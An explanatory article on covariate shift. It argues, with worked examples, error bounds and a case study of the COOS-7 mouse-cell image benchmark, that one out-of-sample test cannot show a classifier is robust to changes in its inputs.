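# Why one out-of-sample test does not show that a classifier is robust to covariate shift

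## Covariate shift and the claim that a classifier is robust

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns an input to one of several classes, or gives a score that a threshold turns into a class. Spam filters are classifiers, as are programs that label chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. Developers build a classifier from labelled examples. The source of those examples, including its particular cameras, patients or writing habits, determines the training distribution, which is how often each kind of input appears and with which label. In use, the inputs often come from a different source. Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. A classifier is robust to covariate shift if it keeps performing well through such changes. The usual evidence for robustness is a good result on one dataset from a new place, time or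 instrument, but researchers disagree about how much one such dataset proves.

Much testing stops at the standard procedure, which is to split one collection of labelled examples at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest, called the random held-out set. Suppose a developer has 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs from one animal shelter and sets 2,000 aside at random. A model that has merely memorised the other 8,000 will do badly on the 2,000, so the test can detect memorisation. But both sets come from the same shelter, with the same camera and the same cages, and their make-up differs only by chance. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that developers make the two sets samples of a single distribution by randomising the split. A random split therefore tests only the case in which the distribution has not changed. Cross-validation,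 which repeats the split many times and averages the results, has the same limitation. *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2023) points out that these techniques all assume a stationary world.

The alternative is a shifted test set, which comes from a different source, time, place or instrument than the training data. Photographs from a second shelter would be one example. Medical researchers call testing on such data external validation.

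### What can change between two datasets

Let x be an input and y its correct label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each pair and can be factored as p(x) p(y|x) or as p(y) p(x|y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the main types of shift by which factor changes. Let q be the distribution of the new data.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes from p(x) to q(x), while the labelling rule p(y|x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and is then applied only to cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but nothing in the training data looked like a cartoon cat.

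Under label shift, the joint distribution changes from p(y) p(x|y) to q(y) p(x|y). Some classes become more common, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, more of a doctor's patients have flu in winter, but flu causes the same fever and cough as in summer.

Under concept shift, the labelling rule changes from p(y|x) to q(y|x). For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the right word for the same glass of cola depends on the region. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) notes that concept shift can leave even a well-tuned model miscalibrated, meaning that the probabilities it reports no longer match the real frequencies. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no classifier can be robust to arbitrary concept shift. The textbook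 gives the extreme case in which everyone agrees to call cats dogs and dogs cats. The images would look the same as before, so the classifier could not detect the change from them. Claims of robustness are more modest and concern changes in the inputs.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) complained that authors used different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts, and this has continued. Bayram and Ahmed, for instance, use "concept drift" only when p(x) and p(y|x) change together.

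*Shift Happens* (2021) observes that classifiers that are not Bayes-optimal can do worse after a covariate shift, even though the right answers stay the same. A Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable label for every possible input, so it would lose accuracy only on inputs that are ambiguous for any classifier. Real classifiers fall short of that ideal because training reduces errors where examples are plentiful and barely constrains the model elsewhere.

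Bayram and Ahmed showed the effect with artificial data, which let them hold p(y|x) fixed. They drew 20,000 training points from a bell-shaped distribution, then moved or stretched it to make shifted test sets. With two input variables, the most robust method (random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees) lost between 0.1% and 2.08% of its performance. With four variables, the loss exceeded 25% in most cases. The models were biased toward the regions where training points were dense.

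### Why a fall in accuracy does not identify its cause

Outside such experiments, the types of shift usually occur together. Their definitions also overlap. The frequency of a label, p(y), is the sum of p(x) p(y|x) over all inputs, so a change in p(x) alone will often change p(y). If a clinic starts to see older patients, a disease whose risk rises with age becomes more common among its patients, even though the risk at each age stays the same.

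Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to separate a mixed shift into its parts. One of their examples is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Several things could explain the nine-point drop. Maryland might have more of the people whose employment the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, or it might have kinds of people who are almost absent from West Virginia. Both of those are changes in p(x). Or people with the same recorded characteristics might have jobs at different rates in the two states, which is a change in p(y|x).

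To separate the effect of different inputs from the effect of a different p(y|x), the method trains a second classifier to predict which of the two states a record came from, and gives most weight to the records it can't classify reliably. The weighted inputs have the same distribution in both states, so any remaining difference in the model's error must come from p(y|x). The rest of the drop in performance comes from the difference in inputs.

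Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to census and traffic data. A change in p(y|x) was the main cause in at least 80% of the 169 pairs of datasets between which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Two of their cases show that drops of similar size can have different causes. A model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 lost 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, and the method attributed 89% of that loss to a change in p(y|x). The loss was 11.2 points on a test set built within California to contain far more older people than the training data, and none of it came from a change in p(y|x).

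These figures come from tabular data, and images probably behave differently. Liu and colleagues expect p(y|x) to change less often in images, because the pixels usually contain most of what a person needs to assign the label, whereas a census record omits a great deal about someone's local economy. Even with images, it can be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred. A new scanner changes the look of medical images (covariate shift), and an outbreak changes how many patients are ill (label shift). Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) write in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that both can alter a model's outputs in similar ways. They warn that correcting for label shift may make matters much worse when the real cause is the scanner.

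The definition of covariate shift requires p(y|x) to be the same in both datasets, but the training distribution's p(y|x) has no definite value at an input that distribution never produces. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift is then arbitrary. For example, nobody can establish from photographs alone that the labelling rule stayed the same for cartoons. We can rely on common knowledge to label cartoon cats, but it may not be enough for unfamiliar blood test results. Chen and Xia avoid this problem by comparing each new input with training inputs close to it, while Cai and colleagues confine the comparison to inputs that both datasets share.

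Even data collected for the purpose can attract this kind of objection. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) disputes the term "covariate shift" for a well-known set of microscope images, arguing that the class (which protein the biologists stained) causes the image, not the reverse. The objection seems to matter little for robustness if a viewer can identify the class from the image. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that when the input fully determines the label, the condition for covariate shift holds even if the label causes the input.

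### Measuring errors

A single accuracy figure also conceals which mistakes a classifier makes. Imagine that a classifier sorts 1,000 photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, with these results:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (800 photographs) | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Dog (100 photographs) | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| Fox (100 photographs) | 10% | 30% | 60% |

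This confusion matrix shows what share of each true class the model assigned to each predicted class. The figures on the diagonal are the sensitivities, the share of each class that the model gets right. Sensitivity is 98% for cats but only 60% for foxes.

The classifier mislabels 16 cats, 5 dogs and 40 foxes, so its overall error is 61 in 1,000, or 6.1%. Class-balanced error is the average of the classes' error rates, regardless of how common each class is. Here it is the average of 2%, 5% and 40%, or about 15.7%. Suppose the next dataset has 800 foxes and 100 each of cats and dogs, and the classifier's error rate on each class is unchanged. Overall error rises to 32.7%, while class-balanced error stays at about 15.7%. Researchers who compare datasets with different mixtures of classes therefore often prefer class-balanced error.

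Neither number shows what the classifier mistakes foxes for. If the classifier labelled 30% of the foxes in a second dataset as cats and 10% as dogs, every sensitivity and both error rates would match the table, but the pattern of errors would be different, which matters to someone who must keep foxes away from a cattery.

Many medical models give a score instead of a class, and their developers usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three patients with a disease, and 0.45 and 0.2 to two without it. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. If every score were half as large at another hospital, the ranking and the AUROC would be unchanged,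 but the sensitivity of an alarm set at 0.5 would drop from two patients in three to none.

### Shortcuts

Some of the worst failures under covariate shift come from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a model can score well by detecting grass and then fail on a cow at the beach.

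Geirhos and colleagues built a small example to show why ordinary testing misses this. They trained a neural network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training data, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three classify a random held-out set correctly, because it has the same positions and sizes. The network had learned position, and its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

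A star is still a star after it is moved, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense. The example also shows that a test's result depends on which shift the tester chooses. Geirhos and colleagues remark that testing on images with random sizes would immediately reveal a rule that counts pixels. A rule that relies on position would still score perfectly on those images if the positions were left unchanged.

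### Three claims that sound alike

When a classifier makes few errors on photographs from a second shelter, its developer might make any of three claims. The first, a test result, is that the classifier did well on this dataset. This requires little more than correct labels and enough photographs. The second, a forecast, is that the classifier will do well at a particular shelter in Leeds next year. This goes beyond the data, but because it is about a specific shelter, a few hundred labelled photographs from there would be a good check. The third, a robustness claim, is that the classifier copes with covariate shift.

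A claim of robustness to covariate shift covers many possible datasets, and a classifier's error can differ greatly between them. Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x. Under covariate shift, the classifier and p(y|x) stay the same, so r(x) does too. Only the frequencies of the inputs change, and the error on a new dataset is the average of r(x) weighted by the new frequencies q(x). Suppose a wildlife camera's classifier is wrong on 2% of daylight pictures, 10% of night pictures and 40% of pictures taken in snow. Two datasets that are both covariate shifts of its training data can then give very different errors. The error is 5.2% if the dataset is 60% daylight and 40% night, and 21% if it is half daylight and half snow.

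A test measures one of these weighted averages. To call the classifier robust is to claim that the average stays low for every q(x) in some family of distributions. If the family contains every conceivable q(x), it includes those that put all their weight on the classifier's worst inputs, so the claim means that the classifier is hardly ever wrong on any input, which few people would defend. A sensible robustness claim must therefore be limited to specified changes (for example, any camera but not any animal), and it still covers many datasets that nobody has collected.

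Some researchers state the family explicitly. In distributionally robust optimisation, which Liu and colleagues include in their comparisons, the developer specifies a set of distributions in advance and trains the model to limit its worst error over that set. More often, researchers leave the family unstated and conclude that a classifier is robust because it did well on one shifted test set. Lu, Schormann and colleagues (2019), in *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks*, warned against drawing that conclusion after comparing a classifier's mistakes on different sets of cell images. The dispute is usually over whether the test result supports a claim about all the other datasets in the family, not over the result itself.

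## What a single test set can and cannot establish

A test on one shifted dataset can miss any weakness on inputs that the dataset rarely contains. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier is wrong on 1% of clear photographs (group A), 2% of dim ones (group B), 30% of those taken through wire mesh (group C) and 40% of those showing newborn animals (group D). The shelter that supplied the training data has mostly clear photographs. Three other shelters have different mixtures because one is badly lit, one photographs its animals through cage mesh, and one takes in abandoned litters. The correct label for a given photograph is the same at every shelter, so this is pure covariate shift and the four error rates stay fixed.

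| Source | A: clear | B: dim | C: mesh | D: newborn | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training shelter | 90% | 8% | 1% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Dim shelter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 1% | 2.4% |
| Mesh shelter | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Litter shelter | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 16.7% |

The error rate at the dim shelter is 0.30 × 1% + 0.68 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% + 0.01 × 40%, or 2.36% before rounding. Dim photographs went from 8% of the data to 68%, but the error rose by only 0.6 points because the classifier was already good at dim photographs and the dim shelter has no more mesh or newborns than the training shelter. A developer who tested only there would probably be reassured by such a small rise after such an obvious change, and would miss the classifier's weaknesses on mesh and newborns. The mesh shelter would have exposed the first weakness and the litter shelter the second.

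A test set contains more information than its average. In 1,000 photographs from the dim shelter, the classifier would make about 24 mistakes, and about seven of them would be on the 20 photographs that show mesh or newborns. Someone who checked the mistakes by hand might notice this, but they would have to think of the right groups, and each group would have very few photographs. Three mistakes in ten mesh photographs are compatible with a true error rate from about 7% to 65%.

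The average alone supports the weaker conclusion that at most 4.7% of the dim shelter's photographs are of a kind the classifier gets wrong at least half the time. A larger share would by itself push the error above 2.36%. This gives some reassurance to the dim shelter, but very little to a shelter where such photographs are common.

### How much worse the next dataset can be

The result on one dataset does limit the error on another if the two are similar enough. Let q be the distribution of the test set and q' that of a later dataset, and suppose that no input is more than M times as likely under q' as under q. As before, r(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x. Then:

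error on q' = sum of q'(x) r(x)

= sum of [q'(x) / q(x)] × q(x) r(x)

≤ M × sum of q(x) r(x) = M × error on q.

The second line multiplies and divides by q(x), and the third holds because the ratio in brackets is at most M. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, use this inequality to argue that covariate shift need not make learning much harder. A developer who can make the error on the training distribution as low as they like can handle the shift by aiming for an error M times lower.

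For an existing classifier, the bound weakens quickly as M grows. The share of mesh photographs is 40 times as large at the mesh shelter as at the dim shelter, so M is 40. The bound on the classifier's error at the mesh shelter is therefore 40 × 2.36%, or 94%, while its true error there is 12.7%. Once M passes 42, the bound exceeds 100% and rules out no error rate.

Someone who knows the error rate of each group can compute a sharper limit. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) studies the highest error a model could have on any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data. Setting that share to 1/M gives exactly the datasets in which no input is more than M times as likely as in the test distribution. The highest possible error is then the average of r(x) over the worst 1/M of the test distribution. If M is 10, for example,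 the worst tenth of the dim shelter's photographs consists of all the newborns, all the mesh and some dim photographs, with an average error of 8.6%.

| M | Simple bound (M × 2.36%) | Worst case, if the group error rates are known |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 8.6% |
| 40 | 94.4% | 28.4% |
| 100 | no limit | 40% |

Li and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse. A developer sets the highest acceptable error and works out how small a subpopulation can get before its error might exceed that limit. If the limit is 10%, the answer for the dim shelter is about 8% of the photographs, so the classifier stays within the limit as long as no kind of photograph becomes more than 12 times as common. This seems far more useful than saying "the classifier is robust". However, nobody observes r(x) directly, because we only see whether each photograph was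 classified correctly. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate the error from attributes that the developer picks, and the choice of attributes can matter a great deal. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, a dosing model's errors varied across combinations of age and race in ways that did not show up for age or race alone.

The right-hand column of the table rises towards 40%, the classifier's error on newborns, because a large enough M allows a dataset containing only newborns. Claiming robustness to every covariate shift therefore means making a claim about every input, which an average over one dataset cannot establish.

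If the test set contains no examples of some kind of input, no value of M is large enough. The mesh shelter has no newborns, so a test there puts no limit on the error on newborns. If the classifier got every newborn wrong, its error at the litter shelter could be as high as about 53%, and the result at the mesh shelter would still be 12.7%. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) also estimate worst cases from a single dataset. They warn that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will do in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

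Even when two datasets cover the same range of inputs, M may be infinite. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that most theory assumes a finite M, which may not hold in practice. In one of their simulations, Bayram and Ahmed moved the centre of a bell-shaped distribution by three standard deviations along one axis. The ratio q'(x)/q(x) is then about 90 at the new centre and keeps growing beyond it. Random forests nevertheless lost only 0.11% of their accuracy in one such experiment, while logistic regression, a simpler method, lost 8.72%. An infinite M therefore means only that the first result can't settle whether a classifier will fail, and is not evidence that it will.

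How often large ratios occur matters more than the largest ratio, and *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* identifies this frequency as the crucial property for controlling error. For example, we can count the classifier as wrong on every new input that is more than ten times as likely as before, and apply the bound to the rest. If the centre of a normal distribution moves by one standard deviation, only 3.6% of the new inputs are more than ten times as likely as before, so the new error is at most ten times the old one plus 3.6 percentage points. If the centre moves by three standard deviations, the share rises to 77%, which makes the limit useless.

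### Shifts as draws from a population

These bounds cover every shift of a given size, including ones that may never happen. A tester can say more by treating datasets as random draws from a population, such as the datasets from all the shelters in a country. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) do this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They assume that each dataset's distribution is an independent draw from the same source, and ask what the observed datasets imply about the next one.

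The simplest version needs only a definition of failure, say an error above 5%. Let f be the share of shifts in the population that the classifier would fail. The chance that it passes k independent tests in a row is (1 − f)^k. The 95% upper limit on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Tests passed, with no failure | 95% upper limit on the share of shifts the classifier would fail |
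|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

The first row shows that one pass can't rule out failure on most shifts by the usual statistical standard, not that such failure is probable. A classifier that fails 94% of shifts would still pass a single random test 6% of the time. Doctors face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out that after n operations without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (for n above 30). For 59 datasets, this rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 5.1% on the failure rate.

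The formula leaves out whatever else is known about the classifier, so a tester with good grounds for optimism may reasonably end up below these limits. But those grounds have to come from somewhere other than the one test. Someone who started by treating every value of f as equally likely would still have an upper limit of 78% after one pass. Probably the best grounds for optimism are that results on different shifted datasets are often correlated, as researchers have found in object recognition.

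In this calculation, k is the number of datasets, not photographs. Andrews and colleagues state explicitly that only more datasets, not more observations per dataset, help establish how much results vary between datasets. With a hundred thousand photographs from the dim shelter, k would still be 1, although we could estimate the error rate there almost exactly.

The result of a single test can depend heavily on which dataset is used. "The Transfer Performance of Economic Models" uses data from 44 groups of experimental subjects to test models that predict how much money people consider equal in value to a gamble. Each model was tested on groups it had not been trained on, and its error was expressed as a multiple of the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to the test group itself, so 1 is about as good as possible. For random forests, the 5th percentile of these multiples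 was 1.02 and the 95th was 6.42. A researcher with only one new group could have found an error close to the lowest achieved or more than six times as high. For a standard economic model of risky choice, the range was 1.02 to 2.62, although random forests had done slightly better in most groups when the training and test data came from the same group. The two methods differed little across groups that had faced the same gambles, so the gap was probably caused by a change in the mix of gambles, which is a change in p(x). With several datasets, researchers can also compute a prediction interval, a range expected to contain the result on the next one.

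All of this assumes that the draws are independent and representative, which they seldom are in real test sets. It is not always clear what counts as one draw. Of the 44 groups, 30 came from a single paper. If one team's groups resemble each other, those 30 provide less information about other teams' groups than 30 groups from separate papers would. Andrews and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with each paper as one draw, but they could not have known beforehand that they would.

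Representativeness is the harder condition to meet, because researchers mostly test on the datasets they can get. Suppose a classifier would fail at 30% of hospitals, and those hospitals are a third as likely as the others to share their data, perhaps because they have older equipment and fewer research staff. The classifier would then fail on only 12.5% of the available datasets, and it would have a 26% chance of passing ten tests in a row. If the ten hospitals were picked at random from the whole population, that chance would be less than 3%. Andrews and colleagues mention a real case from economics, a series of energy-conservation experiments whose sites had characteristics related to the size of the effect.

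They also calculate the effect of such selection. If n datasets are random draws, the chance that the next one is no worse than the worst so far is at least n/(n + 1). That is 91% for ten datasets and 50% for one, since either of two random draws is equally likely to be the worse. If some kinds of dataset are up to G times more or less common in actual use than among the datasets researchers collect, this minimum falls to n/(n + G²) for a classifier that needs no further training. If G is 3, it is 53% for ten datasets and 10% for one. In practice nobody knows G. Subbaswamy and colleagues argue similarly, without the mathematics, that even several datasets support only limited conclusions if testers cannot say how the datasets differ or if the datasets are not diverse enough.

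### When one test set is enough

One dataset is enough when it represents the only setting where the classifier will be used. For example, a random sample from the shelter in Leeds is enough for a forecast about that shelter. M is then 1, so sampling noise is the only remaining uncertainty, and tests at other shelters would add little. With 12 mistakes in 500 photographs, the true error is probably between 1% and 4%.

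Such a result goes out of date, however. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that one favourable external validation is not enough in medicine, because patients and measurement procedures vary, and both change over time. The variation matters less to a hospital that tests a model on its own patients with its own instruments. Change over time still matters, because the hospital will use the model after the test, on patients who may differ from those in the sample.

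One dataset can also be enough if it is known to be harder than all the others in every respect that matters. Suppose shelters' photographs differ only in blur, and the classifier's error never falls as blur increases. A good result on the most blurred photographs that any shelter produces would then show that the classifier does well on every shelter's photographs.

Most shifts can't be ranked like this. Suppose the developer discovers the problem with mesh and retrains the classifier until its error on those photographs is 2%, with the other rates unchanged. Error at the mesh shelter drops from 12.7% to 1.5%. The classifier now does well on a dataset that its predecessor handled poorly, because mesh was the only thing that made that dataset hard, but its error at the litter shelter is still 16.7%.

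A test set from elsewhere can closely resemble the original data, or differ from it and still be easier for a classifier. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, tested a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) on three outside groups of patients. To measure how different each group was, they trained a second model to distinguish its patients from those in the original data. For one group this second model had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than guessing, so testing on that group was close to repeating the test on the original population. The other two groups were easier to tell apart from the original patients, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.68. Yet the diagnostic model ranked patients better in these groups, with an AUROC of 0.82 in one and 0.85 in the other, compared with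 0.79 in its development data. Their patients varied more in predicted risk, which makes ranking easier. In the group with the highest AUROC, however, the predicted risks were systematically too low.

### False alarms

In principle, a bad result can prove more than a good one, because one shelter where a classifier fails is enough to refute the claim that it copes with photographs from any shelter. But the bad result may have another cause, such as chance in a small sample. A classifier with a true error rate of 2.36% will make three or more mistakes on a sample of 50 photographs about one time in nine, giving an apparent error rate of at least 6%. Case mix can also make a model look worse than it is. If the patients at a new hospital are unusually alike, a model's AUROC will tend to fall there even if its predictions are as accurate as ever.

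The way researchers build a test set can also make it harder than they intended. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. A team built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by following the original procedure as closely as possible, but classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set. The team had tried to make the new photographs as easy to recognise as the old ones by showing candidates to paid annotators, recording what share of them agreed with each label, and matching the two sets on that share.

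Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten annotators per photograph, the recorded share was noisy, and the candidates for the new set were probably less clear on average than the photographs in ImageNet. A candidate with a high recorded share was therefore more likely to be a less clear photograph that had scored well by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 annotators, average agreement was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one, whereas the first measurements had put the new set slightly ahead. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The classifiers did make more mistakes on the new photographs, but most of the drop was not evidence that they fail on new photographs as clear as the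 old ones.

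## Cell images: one classifier, two shifted test sets, different mistakes

Microscopy is well suited to testing a classifier on several shifts, because a laboratory can grow the same kinds of cell again and photograph them on another day or with another instrument. Lu and colleagues did this to build COOS-7, a public collection of 132,209 images of mouse cells with one training set and four test sets. They found that the same classifier failed on different cells, and in different ways, depending on the test set.

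### The images and the test sets

Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, centred on one cell, and has two channels. One channel shows a fluorescent protein that marks a particular part of the cell, and the other shows a dye that marks the nucleus. The task is to identify which of seven proteins the cell contains. The proteins mark the endoplasmic reticulum or ER (membranes where the cell makes many of its proteins), the Golgi (which sorts and packages proteins), early endosomes (small sacs that carry material taken in from outside), peroxisomes, the inner membrane of the mitochondria, the cytosol (the fluid inside the cell) and the nuclear envelope. Some of these look alike. For example, the Golgi and the peroxisomes both appear as bright dots, but the Golgi tends to surround the nucleus while peroxisomes are spread more evenly.

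The cells grew on plates with 384 small wells, and each well held cells with one protein. The arrangement differed from plate to plate, which made it hard for a classifier to use a well's position as a shortcut. Over two years, the team imaged 95 plates, typically about a week apart. A collaborating institution grew and imaged four of the plates on its own microscope, which was the same model. Lu and colleagues then discarded wells with defects or contamination and divided the rest as follows:

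| Dataset | Source of the images | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Four plates per protein | 41,456 |
| Test1 | The same plates, chosen at random | 10,364 |
| Test2 | The same plates, but other wells, all at the edge | 17,021 |
| Test3 | Two new plates per protein, from later days | 32,596 |
| Test4 | One new plate per protein, from another day and the second microscope | 30,772 |

Test1 is a random held-out set. For Test2, they chose wells at the edge because temperature and humidity affect those wells more. For Test3, they took the two latest plates for each protein, most of them months newer than the training plates. They describe the four sets as having increasing covariate shift. A person could still easily tell the seven proteins apart by eye in every set.

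### The classifiers

Lu and colleagues trained 25 classifiers, using only the training set. They obtained features (numbers that summarise an image) in four ways. The first was DeepLoc, an 11-layer neural network that other researchers had designed for images of yeast cells. Lu and colleagues trained it on 80% of the training images and kept the version that did best on the remaining 20%. The second was VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, which they used without further training. They gave it only the protein channel because adding the nucleus channel made its results worse. The third was a self-supervised network, which learned from the training images without their labels by predicting how the protein would look in one cell from how it looked in another. The fourth was a set of texture features, calculated with fixed formulas that describe brightness and how it varies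 between nearby pixels.

They then trained three simple classifiers on each set of features: k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the 11 most similar training images; logistic regression, which adds up weighted features; and random forests. They reported results for features from three layers of VGG16 and three layers of the self-supervised network. DeepLoc can also classify images by itself ("end-to-end"), which brings the total to 25 classifiers.

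### Overall error

The table gives the class-balanced error of nine of the classifiers, in per cent:

| Features | Classifier | Test1 | Test2 | Test3 | Test4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLoc | End-to-end | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| DeepLoc | Nearest neighbours | 1.3 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| DeepLoc | Logistic regression | 1.1 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| DeepLoc | Random forest | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
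| Self-supervised, layer 4 | Logistic regression | 1.5 | 1.9 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Self-supervised, layer 5 | Logistic regression | 2.5 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| VGG16, layer 4_2 | Logistic regression | 3.9 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Texture | Logistic regression | 6.8 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Texture | Nearest neighbours | 11.8 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 25.6 |

End-to-end DeepLoc made about six times as many errors on Test3 as on the random held-out set, and more than four times as many on Test4. Its error rate barely changed on edge wells from the same plates. All 25 classifiers did worse on both Test3 and Test4 than on Test1.

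Test4 changes more conditions than Test3, yet 22 of the 25 classifiers made fewer errors on Test4. The exceptions were the three that used texture features. Perhaps the months that passed before the Test3 plates mattered more than a second microscope of the same model, or perhaps the Test4 plates happened to resemble the training plates. Either way, the number of changed conditions was a poor guide to a test set's difficulty, and which test set was harder depended on the features.

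The best choice of classifier also depended on the test set. Among the four versions of DeepLoc, logistic regression was the worst on Test3 and the best on Test4. These gaps are small (0.9 points on Test3 and 1.3 on Test4), so they may be partly due to chance. The reversal was larger for logistic regression on layer 5 of the self-supervised network, which was 3.4 points worse than the table's VGG16 classifier on Test3 and 1.1 points better on Test4. It ranked 19th of all 25 classifiers on Test3 and fifth on Test4.

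The two test sets did agree on the broad order. The four versions of DeepLoc took the top four places on both, and the rank correlation across all 25 classifiers is about 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Someone with either set would have been right to choose DeepLoc's features, but could not have relied on that set to choose between close competitors or to decide whether a classifier was good enough. A laboratory that required an error below 6% would have accepted five of the 25 classifiers on Test4 and none on Test3.

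### Which cells the classifiers got wrong

The confusion matrices differ more than the overall errors do. Most of the trouble involved the Golgi and the early endosomes:

| Features | Test set | Golgi sensitivity | Endosome sensitivity | Endosomes labelled ER | Endosomes labelled Golgi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLoc | Test1 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepLoc | Test3 | 84.8% | 75.6% | 17.7% | 5.2% |
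| DeepLoc | Test4 | 99.0% | 68.4% | 7.8% | 23.5% |
| Self-supervised | Test1 | 98.1% | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Self-supervised | Test3 | 74.9% | 73.1% | 21.2% | 2.9% |
| Self-supervised | Test4 | 98.4% | 64.7% | 6.8% | 26.1% |
| VGG16 | Test1 | 93.8% | 95.4% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| VGG16 | Test3 | 84.8% | 77.8% | 16.3% | 4.3% |
| VGG16 | Test4 | 86.6% | 73.6% | 7.8% | 16.6% |

The DeepLoc rows are for the end-to-end classifier. The others are for logistic regression on layer 4 of the self-supervised network and layer 4_2 of VGG16.

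On Test3, DeepLoc had trouble with three of the seven classes. It missed about 15% of the Golgi cells, labelling most of those as mitochondria or peroxisomes. It also missed 8% of the peroxisomes and 24% of the endosomes. On Test4, its miss rate fell back to 1% for the Golgi and 1.5% for peroxisomes. Endosomes accounted for more than four-fifths of its class-balanced error there. Its average error on the other six classes was about 1%, no worse than on the random held-out set.

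DeepLoc did badly on endosomes in both sets, mistaking them mainly for ER on Test3 and mainly for Golgi on Test4. The other two classifiers in the table did the same, although they used very different features, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of DeepLoc's training. The cells themselves probably looked different. Lu and colleagues noticed that the typical endosome image varied between the sets, possibly because of cell shape or the microscope's lighting.

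The mistakes on the Golgi depended on the classifier as well as the test set. With the self-supervised features, Golgi sensitivity fell to 74.9% on Test3 but was 98.4% on Test4. With VGG16 features, it was low on both, at 84.8% and 86.6%. The VGG16 classifier misclassified between 8% and 9% of Golgi cells as peroxisomes in both sets, perhaps because its input did not include the nucleus, which helps to tell the two apart. Golgi cells in Test4 were therefore easy for two of the classifiers to recognize but hard for VGG16.

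### What either test set alone would have suggested

DeepLoc finds 99% of Golgi cells in Test4 but misses about one in seven in Test3, even though Test4 seems to be the larger change. Test3's plates were imaged on the original microscope, while Test4's cells were grown at another institution and imaged on a new day with a new microscope. A biologist who wanted to use DeepLoc to study the Golgi and had only Test4 might reasonably, but mistakenly, conclude that Golgi recognition is robust and that only endosomes need work.

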